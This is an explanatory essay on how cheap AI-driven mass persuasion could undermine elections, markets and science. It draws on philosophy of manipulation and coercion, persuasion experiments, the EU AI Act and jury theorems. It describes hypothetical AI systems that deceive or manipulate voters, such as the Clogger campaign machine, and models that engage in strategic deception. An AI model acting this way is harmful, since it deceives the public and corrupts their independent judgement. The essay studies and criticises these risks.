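# Cheap mass persuasion as a threat to democracy and independent thought

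## What is the thought experiment, and what does it claim?

Mass persuasion is the attempt to change what a large population believes or chooses. Governments, churches, parties and advertisers have practised it for centuries, and it has always taken a great deal of money and labour. In a thought experiment that recurs in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), someone can change the minds of a small share of a population, on any subject, with almost no money or labour. The question is what would then happen to the institutions that depend on people making up their own minds.

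In its extreme form, the imagined power is mind control, the power to install a chosen belief or choice in a person, whatever the reasons for or against it. Perfect mind control over an electorate would make its elections worthless. The weak form is harder to assess. It is a device that changes the minds of two in every hundred people exposed to it and costs a few cents per person. It works equally well for true and false conclusions, and it serves whoever pays. The paying party is the persuader, and each person exposed is a target. Any given target will almost certainly resist, and could reasonably feel that the device poses no threat to them. The argument is that the device would still seriously damage elections, markets and science.

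### The argument in five premises

The argument has no single author or canonical text. The version below is a reconstruction from parts found in essays, forum comments and academic papers.

1. Elections, markets and science work by combining many people's judgements.
2. They need those judgements to answer to reasons, and not to one sender.
3. A weak influence applied to everyone shifts the combined result, even if most people resist it.
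4. Low cost removes the old limit on trying.
5. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, approach such a device.

If all five hold, whoever can pay will be able to influence the results of elections, markets and science without giving anyone a good reason to change their mind.

Premise 1 is mostly descriptive. An election adds up votes, a market price reflects what many buyers and sellers think a thing is worth, and a scientific field settles a question when enough researchers read the evidence the same way. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes advances in AI as a danger to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well.

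Premise 2 is conceptual and includes a value judgement, because it concerns what the combining is for. It does not object to persuasion as such. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, points out that democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep authority. Ideally, voters and policymakers weigh the evidence for several views and yield to the "unforced force of the better argument". With the imagined device, an argument's success no longer depends on its quality, since the device would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. *Should There Be Limits on Persuasive Technologies?* makes the related complaint that emotional appeals threaten a political system's legitimacy when they move voters in whatever direction someone with power and money wants. Premise 2 can stand whether or not this kind of influence amounts to manipulation, which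 exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making.

The words "one sender" matter as much as the word "reasons". When a thousand people judge a question separately, they err in different directions and many of their mistakes cancel, but when one persuader has influenced them all, they err in the same direction. Burtell and Woodside (2023) suggest in *Artificial Influence* that if machines came to hold most of a society's persuasive power, human beliefs might become highly correlated with the machines' beliefs, or might depend on the very small group of people who administer the machines.

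Premise 3 is mostly arithmetic. If an electorate splits 51 to 49 and the device moves two in every hundred voters from the larger side to the smaller, the result becomes 49 to 51, even though the other ninety-eight vote as they would have anyway. Whether this would happen in a real election depends on whether the people who changed their minds go on to vote, whether anyone corrects them first, and whether a rival pushes back with an equally strong device.

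Premise 4 combines an empirical claim about costs with a prediction about incentives. Persuasion on a national scale has so far required a very large budget. *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* puts the cost of the 2020 US presidential and congressional elections at $14.5 billion, and worldwide advertising spending at $780 billion a year. At five cents a person, using the imagined device once on 200 million people would cost $10 million, less than a thousandth of the cost of those elections.

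*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models this incentive mathematically. An elite wants to enact a policy worth *H* to it and needs the support of half the public. Shifting support by a share *x* costs *c(x)*, and each additional increment costs more than the last. If the elite has no later contest to consider, it pays for persuasion only when support falls short of one half by no more than Δ, where *c*(Δ) = *H*, and it then buys exactly the missing share. Cheaper persuasion makes Δ larger, so more contests become worth trying to win. For example, if the cost is *k* times the square of the shift, Δ is the square root of *H/k*. If technology cuts *k* to a hundredth, Δ grows tenfold, so an elite that would once have closed a gap of at most one percentage point will now close a gap of up to ten.

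In the model, an elite that expects its wishes to change also has a reason to keep the public near an even split, because a divided public is the cheapest to sway next time. When two opposed elites alternate in power, each may instead prefer to push opinion to where the other cannot afford to move it back, and cheaper persuasion can then either raise or lower polarisation. Kunievsky deduces these results from assumptions about costs and motives and does not test them on data. They do support the core of premise 4, that the powerful can choose public opinion once persuasion is cheap enough.

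It is less clear who would gain most from the low cost. It could in principle spread power more widely, since poorer persuaders could afford it too. But Burtell and Woodside expect the advantage to shift towards those with money, personal data and AI expertise, and say money alone might be enough if a commercial provider sold persuasion as a service.

Premise 5 is wholly empirical. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes a large language model as a program that learns the patterns of human language use from a body of text, often hundreds of billions of words or more, and uses them to make predictions. Given the beginning of a text, the model computes which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the calculation. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and write helpful replies. The resulting model can converse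 on almost any subject and hold millions of conversations at once, each fitted to the person on the other side, without anyone recruiting or paying canvassers.

The imagined device is general, cheap and obedient to its customer, and language models share all three features to some degree. A paper in *Science*, *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, states that these models now let influence campaigns reach unprecedented scale and precision, and cites experiments in which most models could cheaply produce election falsehoods that seemed more human than text written by people. A model that can write a convincing falsehood cannot necessarily make people believe it. Burtell and Woodside suggest that AI might persuade better than a person because it can draft many replies and pick the most effective, never tires, and has no reputation to protect. They also suggest that it might persuade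 less well, because it has no body language or first-hand experience to report, people often distrust new technology, and it is unknown whether people conform to a program in a private chat as they do to those around them.

The first four premises support the conditional claim that a cheap, weak, all-purpose persuader would do damage if it existed. Premise 5 turns that claim into a warning about the present. Someone can accept the conditional and still think that language models persuade too weakly for it to matter yet, and conceptual argument can't settle that dispute. The argument would also fail if groups turned out to absorb or correct small shared pushes easily, even if language models were very persuasive.

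### Forerunners

The imagined device has several earlier versions, most of them either stronger or stranger than the two-in-a-hundred one. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophy of AI, imagined a future system that would produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion, including a moral one, tailored to whatever audience the user specified. He thought that once such systems existed, nobody could join a discussion, online or offline, without risking that someone would hijack their values.

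*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, opens with that comment and a reply of sorts from another commenter, Benquo, who wondered whether most people already live in such a world. For them, taking arguments at face value would be a security vulnerability. Without filters they trusted, they would sensibly ignore clever arguments and ask only whether the speaker seems friendly, judging by signs of group membership that are hard to fake. This adds a harm that the five premises leave out, because a population that knows about the device may protect itself by no longer listening to arguments at all. Its judgements would then no longer depend on reasons, even among people the device had never reached.

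Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation and said he did not think AI-powered propaganda was likely to drive the world insane. He expected that persuasion tools would probably improve gradually and slowly, that defences would improve too, and that society's collective reasoning would deteriorate somewhat, but not massively. That forecast is compatible with the weak form of the thought experiment, in which a small shift is enough. However, it challenges premise 4, because if defences improve along with the tools, the cost of changing a mind may fall much more slowly than the cost of sending a message.

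A year later, Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, examined more closely whether the technology was feasible, drawing heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. She began with reasons for doubt. Because our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change a person's important actions in a short exchange. The record of propaganda and canvassing seemed consistent with that, since the effects found in earlier studies were small, such as one or two percentage points of vote share. But most of those attempts had involved very little contact, sometimes minutes of television a week. Friends and spouses, who spend much more time with a person, probably influence opinions far more than advertisements do, and an AI companion or assistant could spend that much time with everyone.

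She then defined success. In her most demanding case, a person is warned that an AI character may lie and show fake evidence, then talks to it and has about a 50% chance of coming away trusting it above all other sources for the next few days. She gave a 15% chance that about $100 million of dedicated effort could achieve this at least a year before AI systems became capable of long-range strategic planning. She gave 30% to each of two milder cases: a companion with as much influence on opinions as a charismatic and opinionated partner, and an assistant that its user trusts over human friends on questions the user cannot check. She called these estimates "very made-up numbers". She also calculated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay people to hold 30 million ten-minute conversations with a system and report their opinions afterwards, which would provide a lot of data on what works.

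Barnes thought the whole threat was perhaps a tenth as large as that of AI systems seeking power for themselves, but her pessimistic scenario is very close to premise 2. In that scenario, what people believe depends on who has the most power and the most will to spread a belief, and hardly at all on the quality of the arguments. Her example of the result is Lysenkoism, in which the Soviet state imposed a false theory of heredity on its biologists.

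The best-known election version comes from Archon Fung, a political scientist, and Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, both at Harvard. In *Here's what it might look like if A.I. is deployed*, Fung and Lessig (2023) imagined a machine called Clogger, which a campaign hires and whose only objective is to maximise the chance that the campaign's candidate wins. A language model writes messages for each voter. The machine uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to find out which messages change votes and make the next ones more effective. Over the months of a campaign, the messages become a running conversation that takes each voter's earlier replies into account.

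Clogger's messages would not have to be true, or even political. It might send an opponent's likely voters so much about their favourite sport that they miss political news, or time off-putting advertisements to coincide with the opponent's own. It might also make it seem that a voter's friends and family support its candidate. In this respect Clogger goes beyond the device in the five premises, because it could change how people vote without changing any of their views.

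If one party used Clogger, the other would feel compelled to use a similar machine, which Fung and Lessig call Dogger, and the party with the more effective machine would win. They conclude that such an election "would no longer be democratic", even though the speeches, voting and counting took place as usual. The winner might carry out the party's programme, which had little to do with why people voted as they did, or might do whatever the machine predicted would secure re-election. In their view, rivalry does not solve the problem, even when the machines are closely matched, because voters' reasons no longer play a part on either side.

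Fung and Lessig also illustrate how small the effect of each message could be. They suggest a disclaimer telling the voter that Clogger sent a message because it would raise the chance of a vote for the candidate by 0.0002%, an invented figure. Read as percentage points, that is two chances in a million. One such message to each of 100 million voters would yield 200 expected votes. A thousand messages to each would yield 200,000 if the effects added up and the thousandth message worked as well as the first, which is doubtful.

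### Reach, effect, retention and cost

Four quantities decide how strong any such device is. Reach is the share of the population that receives the message and attends to it. The effect per person reached is the change it produces at the time. Retention is the share of that immediate change still measurable later, for instance on polling day. Cost is what the persuader pays for each person reached. The lasting shift in the population is the product of the first three:

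lasting shift = reach × effect × retention

Suppose the device reaches half of a population of 100 million and changes the views of 2% of the people it reaches, and that 40% of those changes last until they matter. The lasting shift is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.4% of the population, which is 400,000 people. At five cents per person reached, the campaign costs $2.5 million, or $6.25 per lasting change of mind. Although 0.4% is only a fifth of the 2% headline figure, the campaign is still cheap by the standards of national politics.

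Because the quantities multiply, the device fails if any one of them is close to zero. Even a brilliant argument has no effect if nobody reads it or everybody forgets it within days. Low cost can make up for poor retention because, as Barnes observes, nobody has to be convinced permanently if they come back for more before the effect wears off. Low cost helps much less with reach. Sending a message may cost almost nothing, but the target's attention is limited and rival persuaders compete for it. This is probably the weakest part of premise 4, since mass persuasion used to be limited partly by the price of producing messages and partly by the difficulty of getting anyone to listen, and language models have clearly lowered only the price.

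### How an experiment measures persuasion

Evidence on the effect per person comes mainly from randomised experiments. Researchers randomly assign some participants to have a persuasive conversation with a language model and the rest to a control group that does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their opinions at the end that is too large to be chance must come from the conversation. Asking people for their opinion before and after the conversation would not be enough without a control group, since they might have changed their answers because of the day's news or because being asked twice made them think.

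Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used this design with adults in the United Kingdom in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with written political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the exchange. In the persuasion group, the researchers instructed a model to argue for a stance fixed in advance, over two to ten turns of conversation. The effect is the average final rating in that group minus the average in the control group, in percentage points. If the persuasion group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is eight points. To measure retention, researchers question the same people again later. A month after one of these experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. This design can't measure reach, because the participants are paid to take part.

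A percentage-point effect on this scale also differs from the share of people who change sides. An average shift of two points could mean that every participant moved two points and nobody went from opposing a policy to supporting it, or that two in every hundred went from complete disagreement to complete agreement while the rest didn't move. Both are cases of partial effectiveness, and both produce the same average. In an election, the number of votes that change depends on how many people started close enough to the middle to cross it.

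## When does influence stop being persuasion and become manipulation or coercion?

A percentage-point effect measures how far opinions moved, but not what moved them. Good arguments, lies and threats could each produce the same two-point shift, yet most people would judge them very differently. Philosophers have tried to explain the difference, and their answers matter for deciding who, if anyone, has grounds to complain about the imagined device.

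Writers on the subject use "persuasion" in two senses. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, reserve it for changing someone's mind with reasons that the person can reflect on and evaluate. Jones and Bergen use it for any influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist, including both rational argument and manipulation. They chose the wider sense partly because a person or machine told to change someone's opinion is likely to mix the two, and because some methods, such as the selective use of facts, are hard to classify as either. Manipulation is therefore still persuasion in the wider sense, though not rational persuasion, while coercion is not persuasion in either sense.

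### Coercion

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" is the starting point for most later work on the subject. On his account, P coerces Q into not doing an action A only if P threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A, and that consequence makes A substantially less attractive to Q. P must make the threat in order to stop Q, and must intend Q to recognise it as a threat. Q must then refrain from A, partly because of the threat. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* points out that coercion in this sense always involves a proposal, and that it occurs only if the target gives in. If the target defies the threat, P has only attempted coercion.

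Nozick also distinguished coercion from unfreedom. *Coercion* (2026), a university course handout, gives two of his examples. A man who doesn't know that the police would catch and punish him is not free to rob a bank, but nobody is coercing him. A successful bluffer does coerce the target, even though the target was free to act because the bluffer could not have carried out the threat. So coercion works through what people believe about their options, even when those beliefs are false.

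The hardest part is telling a threat from an offer. A threat is a proposal to make the target worse off than some baseline, meaning the situation they would otherwise be in, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off. In Nozick's example, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does as he asks. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery. Nozick used whichever of these two baselines the target prefers. The slave prefers what morality requires, so the owner is threatening him.

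Critics objected that a moral distinction should not depend on the target's preferences. Alan Wertheimer, in a 1987 book also called *Coercion*, relied more on the target's rights. On his view, a proposal is coercive if it is wrong to make and leaves the target no reasonable alternative to complying. It is typically wrong because refusing would leave the target worse off than they are entitled to be. He distinguished this moral baseline from two others, what usually happens and what the target expects to happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thought several baselines were useful and the choice among them depended on what was at issue.

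In politics too, whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline. Suppose a governing party promises to repair a district's roads if the district votes for it. If the district has no claim to the repairs, the party is making an offer, though perhaps a corrupt one. If residents are entitled to them like everyone else, the party is threatening to withhold something it owes. We couldn't tell which it was by measuring how many votes the promise changed.

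### Manipulation

According to Susser and colleagues, one person can influence another's decision in broadly two ways, by changing the options or by changing how the other person understands them. Their running example is the manager of a car dealership who wants her staff to work late. She can argue that summer evenings bring in more commission, or she can offer overtime pay, and the staff remain free to say no. If she threatens to fire them, she removes every acceptable alternative, but they still understand their situation and decide accordingly. If she makes that threat without the authority to fire anyone, she deceives them about their options, so they know that she is influencing them but are wrong about how.

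The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz on how manipulation differs from coercion. Unlike coercion, manipulation leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". A coercer needs a target who can weigh up a threat, and a manipulator needs a target whose reasoning can go wrong in a useful direction. Mind control needs neither, because it puts the belief in place without any choosing. The encyclopedia separates everyday manipulation from the wholesale reprogramming of a mind discussed in debates about free will. Philosophers typically take such reprogramming to deprive the victim of free will altogether.

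Philosophers disagree about what a manipulator does. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects a person's decisions without their awareness, and often in a way they could not easily become aware of. In one of their examples, friends know that you want to drink less and that you worry about your weight, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol where you are bound to see them. The articles are accurate and your decision is a good one, but the friends have still manipulated you because you don't know that they planned it. If they openly wave a martini in front of you, they have tempted you without manipulating you, since you know what they are doing and can decide how to respond.

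The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that "hidden" is too vague. A government that puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets doesn't explain the psychology that makes them work, but few people would call this manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that an influence is hidden when it defeats assumptions that people can usually rely on. Smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. If people learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to use the pictures so that smokers would drink instead, they would rightly feel manipulated. On this reading, a chatbot that appears to be a neutral assistant but works for a campaign has a hidden influence, even if every user knows it is a machine.

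Robert Noggle's account, first published in 1996, defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of a standard. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulation in this sense need not be secret. In the 1996 version, the standards are the manipulator's own, so a zealot who sincerely spreads a falsehood does not manipulate anyone. Other philosophers use an objective standard, by which the zealot might be manipulating people.

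The main objection to the hidden-influence view is that some manipulation is open. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide what he wants, and people generally know when someone is trying to make them feel guilty. Susser and colleagues answer that a target who can't resist such pressure has been coerced, and one who could resist but gives in has merely acted on bad reasons. This seems too quick, because pressure can fall between a threat that nobody could reasonably refuse and an ordinary bad reason. The encyclopedia describes a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is best but takes it because refusing would upset an intimidating doctor. The patient could refuse, but only with difficulty, and the philosophers who devised the case count it as manipulation.

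Pressure is also hard to explain with Noggle's theory, because someone can give in to nagging without acquiring a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In 2025 he proposed that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. It is doubtful that pressure always works that way. Another philosopher, Shlomo Cohen, argues that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, only cases that resemble the clear examples to varying degrees.

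This disagreement affects whether mass persuaders can avoid manipulation through disclosure alone. If influence is manipulative because it is secret, an honest notice of who is behind a message and what it is for should be enough. But if manipulation depends on faulty states of mind, a notice helps only to the extent that it prevents or corrects them.

### What makes a belief one's own

The most common explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to govern themselves. People can be autonomous and still be influenced by others. Susser and colleagues call the perfectly uninfluenced decision-maker a fiction and borrow Raz's description of an autonomous person as "part author of his own life". Such a person knows that others have shaped their decisions, but still acts on reasons they regard as their own.

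Philosophers have made this more precise in several ways. Harry Frankfurt's account, which he developed for desires, depends on a person's present attitudes. A desire is truly theirs if, on reflection, they want it to move them. John Christman considers how the desire came about, and requires that the person did not resist the process, or would not have resisted it had they been paying attention. Other philosophers ask whether the person can still respond to reasons and would change course if they met good ones.

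These tests give different results when applied to beliefs installed by the ray. A well-designed ray could make its victim approve of the belief as well as hold it, and the victim would then pass a test like Frankfurt's. They would fail Christman's, because few people would accept a stranger's machine as the source of their convictions. They would also fail the test of responsiveness if no evidence they met changed the belief. Jones and Bergen describe a more demanding ideal, in which rationally persuaded people understand how and why their beliefs changed. Most people could not say where most of their beliefs came from, so Christman's weaker requirement seems more realistic.

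The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. A manipulator typically relies on the target to make a choice, so manipulation does not remove the ability to choose. People also would not always reject being manipulated, since courtship, for example, often involves a fair amount of manipulation. Her argument shows that a manipulated person remains an agent, but it is weaker when applied to deception. Someone who votes for a tax because of a false claim about what it will fund has made a choice, but is less able to get what they wanted from that choice.

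### Four campaigns with the same success rate

Four hypothetical campaigns for a new dam each reach a million voters who planned to vote against it, and each gets 20,000 of them, or 2%, to vote for it instead. The first uses a ray that installs the belief that the dam is worth building. The second uses a chatbot that states only accurate facts. The third uses a chatbot that mixes true and false claims. The fourth threatens to stop legally owed benefit payments to anyone who votes no.

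Using the ray wrongs each of the 20,000, even if the dam is an excellent idea and the belief is true, because the ray gave them nothing to consider. The other 980,000 have a smaller complaint, that someone exposed them to a 2% risk of the same treatment without asking. Telling the victims afterward does little for them. They can reconsider, but because the ray works regardless of reasons, they may stay just as convinced. Consent in advance would make a difference, as it does when someone asks a hypnotist to help with a fear of flying.

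The accurate chatbot may not wrong anyone. If it says who is paying for it and selects facts fairly, it has rationally persuaded 20,000 people, who changed their minds for reasons they can check. Accuracy alone does not guarantee this. Susser and colleagues discuss a message in which Minnesota told its citizens that 90% of them pay their taxes, hoping the rest would follow. The figure was true, but they consider the message plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed it, because its purpose may have been hidden.

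The chatbot could likewise describe every benefit of the dam and never mention the villages that the reservoir would flood. If this is wrong because it conceals something, a clear notice naming the sponsor and its aim would remove most of the wrong, since voters could treat the chatbot as they would a lawyer speaking for a client. On Noggle's account, voters would still be paying attention to the wrong things until they looked for what the chatbot had left out.

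The chatbot that mixes true and false claims deceives people, and both Susser and colleagues and Jones and Bergen treat deception as a form of manipulation. It probably wrongs many more than 20,000 people, since a voter can believe a false figure for the dam's cost and still vote no. The 2% success rate counts only changed votes, so it misses most of the false beliefs. A general warning that some statements may be false would not remove the wrong, because people are poor at telling which ones are false. A specific correction before the vote could remove it for those who see and accept the correction.

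Disclosure is no remedy for the threat, which works only because the target knows about it. Recipients are entitled to the payment, so under Wertheimer's moral baseline the proposal is a threat and not an offer. But it may not coerce everyone who hears it. Susser and colleagues, following the philosopher Joel Rudinow, describe coercion as an incentive that a person could resist only through something like heroism or madness. If 98% of voters resist, most of them presumably have an acceptable alternative, but someone who relies on the payment to cover the rent may have none. The 20,000 who give in may well include many such people. Those who defy the threat have a complaint too, especially if they lose the money.

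Unlike the other methods, the threat changes votes without changing beliefs, so the campaign must be able to find out how each person voted, or convince people that it can. A secret ballot largely defeats the threat but offers no protection against the ray or the chatbots, because people whose beliefs have changed will vote the new way even in private.

### What scale adds

The discussion so far leaves out the villagers whose homes the reservoir would flood. They may never have seen the ray, spoken to a chatbot or received a threat. They would lose their homes because of what the campaign did to strangers, and the campaign could pay to reach more strangers.

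Suppose that each of the million voters has a 2% chance of changing sides, independently of the others. The expected number of switches is 20,000, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 140. About 95% of the time, the campaign will gain between 19,700 and 20,300 votes. At five cents a person, it pays $50,000. It can predict the total to within about 1.5% even though it can't predict what any particular voter will do. Real campaigns are never this certain, because they don't know the exact success rate. If the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, the total could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 30,000.

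A predictable total does not make anyone less free. Insurers can estimate next year's car crashes without causing any of them. But the persuader causes the changes and can decide how many to pay for. Whether this wrongs anyone, and whom, is harder to judge than the individual cases because most theories begin with a single target. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* observes that, since Nozick, most accounts of coercion have explained it by comparing the target's situation with a baseline. That comparison shows very little when each person's situation has hardly changed and only the total has.

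If manipulation is a wrong to individuals, deceiving a million people is far worse than deceiving one only because more people are wronged, and a million honest conversations wrong no one. Susser and colleagues think manipulation is more worrying the more closely it targets a person's particular weaknesses, and they are less concerned about a single message that influences everyone in the same way. Language models can adapt to each person even when they reach millions, so individuals have more reason to worry about manipulative persuasion at scale, but they are still not wronged by being given accurate facts.

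Under Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, the wrong could lie in the relation between the persuader and the public. For Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, without being subject to the other's control, even if it never interferes. A kind master who never gives an order still dominates his slave, because he could give one at any time. Someone who can buy the last 20,000 votes in any close contest might dominate an electorate in a similar way, even in years when they are content with the result and do not intervene.

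Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, make a related claim without relying on Pettit. They argue that language models give powerful actors new ways to project power over users, and that this power grows with the scale at which a model operates, which for the largest technology companies is global. They worry most about systems that arrange the choices people see and steer them towards a political end. They infer much of this from what the component technologies can do, so their paper is better evidence that such power is conceivable than that anyone has it.

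Domination fits some of the four campaigns better than others. Pettit counts force, threats, deception and manipulation as interference, but not honest argument, so the owner of the accurate chatbot does not obviously dominate anyone. A 2% chance of influencing a given voter also gives the persuader little power over that voter. It is more convincing to say that the persuader dominates the electorate as a whole, but only where the vote is close, nobody can reply effectively and no public rule limits what the persuader may do. If a rival can buy the same device, neither side can get its way at will, although both together may have power over the public that the public does not control.

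One objection to these concerns is that persuasion is how democracy is supposed to work. Candidates have always tried to win as many votes as they can with the money they have, and a competent campaign manager can already predict roughly what another week of advertising will achieve. Being good at persuasion does not make a campaign illegitimate. It is also unclear who would have the authority to decide that citizens had heard too many good arguments. Existing law mostly regulates the methods of persuasion rather than its effectiveness. Schneier on Security's *The Peril of Persuasion in the Big Tech Age*, which argues for new limits, mentions American rules that product claims must be truthful, that political advertisers on television must identify themselves, and that pressure from someone in a position of power can invalidate a contract.

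This reply seems right about a chatbot that gives accurate facts and discloses its sponsor. The remaining problem is fairness between persuaders, much like the old problem of campaign spending. But the reply does not justify the imagined device, which gives better arguments no advantage. Although a debater can also argue either side, an audience can hear two debaters, compare them and discount both. The defence of the device depends on whether the public can do the same with it.

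### Can a machine manipulate?

People usually assume that a manipulator has intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether language models do. Some think a model's links with the world are enough for it to have beliefs or intentions, and others think it has only learned patterns in text. In most versions of the thought experiment, this disagreement doesn't matter much, because a customer has the intention. A campaign that instructs a chatbot to deceive voters is deceiving them, just as if it had hired a person to do it.

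The case is harder when there is no such customer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases some measured behaviour, such as buying a product, spending time on the platform or voting for a certain candidate. It could easily settle on methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, even though its designers neither wanted nor foresaw them. One response is that manipulation requires no intention. Another is that it does, so the algorithm only does something similar to manipulation. Michael Klenk defines manipulation by a lack of concern for whether one's influence reveals reasons to the target, which can apply to a system built without that concern.

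Even people can manipulate others without setting out to. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes a woman who, without consciously meaning to, makes her inattentive relatives feel guilty by giving them lavish presents. If Baron is right, developers who reward a system for changing minds and don't check how it does so could be responsible for manipulation they never planned.

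Jones and Bergen suggest looking at how deceptive behaviour arises. A model may produce deceptive text because its training data contained examples, because developers rewarded it for deceiving or persuading people, or because a user's instructions called for it. They call it strategic deception when a system can give true answers but selectively gives false ones where rewards or instructions favour them. This definition distinguishes such a system from one that merely makes mistakes, without claiming anything about what the system wants. The distinction makes no immediate difference to a voter left with a false belief about the dam, but it matters for deciding whom to blame and for predicting whether the falsehoods will all mislead in the same direction.

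### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into law in Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which bans certain manipulative practices. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

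The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission approved draft guidelines on how to interpret it (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2025). The final version, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), is dated 29 July 2025 and does not bind the courts. An amendment of July 2026 kept the existing bans and added others, which take effect on 2 December 2026. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, the new bans cover intimate images made without consent, among other things.

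The words "objective or effect" in Article 5 largely avoid the argument about machine intentions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The ban is otherwise narrow. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that separate duties to label deepfakes and to tell people they are dealing with an AI system apply alongside the ban and are much broader. A chatbot could therefore comply with either the ban or the labelling rules while breaking the other.

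The accurate chatbot would probably be lawful under this provision. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines do not treat AI-personalised advertising as inherently manipulative. A chatbot that concealed its sponsor and chose its facts to exploit a user's weaknesses would be harder to defend.

The provision would mostly not cover the threat, because it is chiefly about influence that people do not notice, and an open threat is neither subliminal nor deceptive. Other laws, including those against intimidating voters, would have to deal with it. However, a bluff might count as deceptive, and a threat aimed at poor people could fall under the neighbouring ban in Article 5(1)(b). Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* summarises that ban as covering AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to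 age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

The chatbot that mixes true and false claims uses a deceptive technique, so it meets the condition that the accurate one does not. The ban could apply if it talked people into a ruinous investment or out of necessary medical treatment. It could apply even if the chatbot persuaded only some of them, because the Act covers distorting the behaviour of a group as well as a person. But the Act sets no percentage at which a small average effect becomes material. It is less clear that the ban would cover the dam vote, because the ban requires harm. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the Commission has physical, psychological, financial and economic harm in mind. Villagers losing their homes might qualify if a court accepted that the chatbot had caused the loss by influencing other voters.

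Even the ray might not be illegal under Article 5(1)(a). The ban covers only AI systems, so the ray would have to count as one. If it did, it would very clearly be using a technique "beyond a person's consciousness", in the Act's phrase. But Arthur Cox reports that the guidelines exclude systems unlikely to cause significant harm, such as those using subliminal techniques to encourage people to quit smoking. If the ray changed 20,000 votes without damaging anyone's health or finances, it is uncertain whether a changed vote would itself count as harm.

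## How does a shared influence weaken the judgement of a group?

A campaign that changes 2% of votes may make the electorate more likely to choose badly, whether or not the campaign is legal. How much more likely depends on why groups judge well, and the basic reason is statistical. Suppose three people guess the weight of a 100-kilogram crate, and their guesses are 80, 110 and 125. These are off by 20, 10 and 25 kilograms, but their average, 105, is off by only 5 because the low guess offsets much of the error in the other two.

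Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) give the exact relation, called the diversity prediction theorem, in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. The squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance, which measures how much the guesses differ. For the crate, the average squared error is 375 and the variance is 350, so the squared error of the average guess is 25, which corresponds to an error of 5 kilograms.

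Now suppose a misleading label makes everyone guess 10 kilograms higher. The average becomes 115 and its squared error rises from 25 to 225. The variance stays at 350 because the three people still disagree by the same amounts, so an observer who saw only their guesses would find no sign of the influence.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Voters usually choose between options rather than submit numbers to be averaged. The classic result for that case comes from the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives its modern form. A group decides by majority between two alternatives, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that voters are competent, meaning that each has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than one half. It also assumes that they are independent, meaning that knowing whether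 one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. If both assumptions hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches one.

If 1,001 voters are each independently right with probability 0.51, the expected number of correct votes is about 511, with a standard deviation of about 16, and the majority is right about 74% of the time. With 100,001 voters, the expected number of correct votes is about 1,000 more than half, with a standard deviation of only 158, so the chance that the majority is wrong is about one in eight billion.

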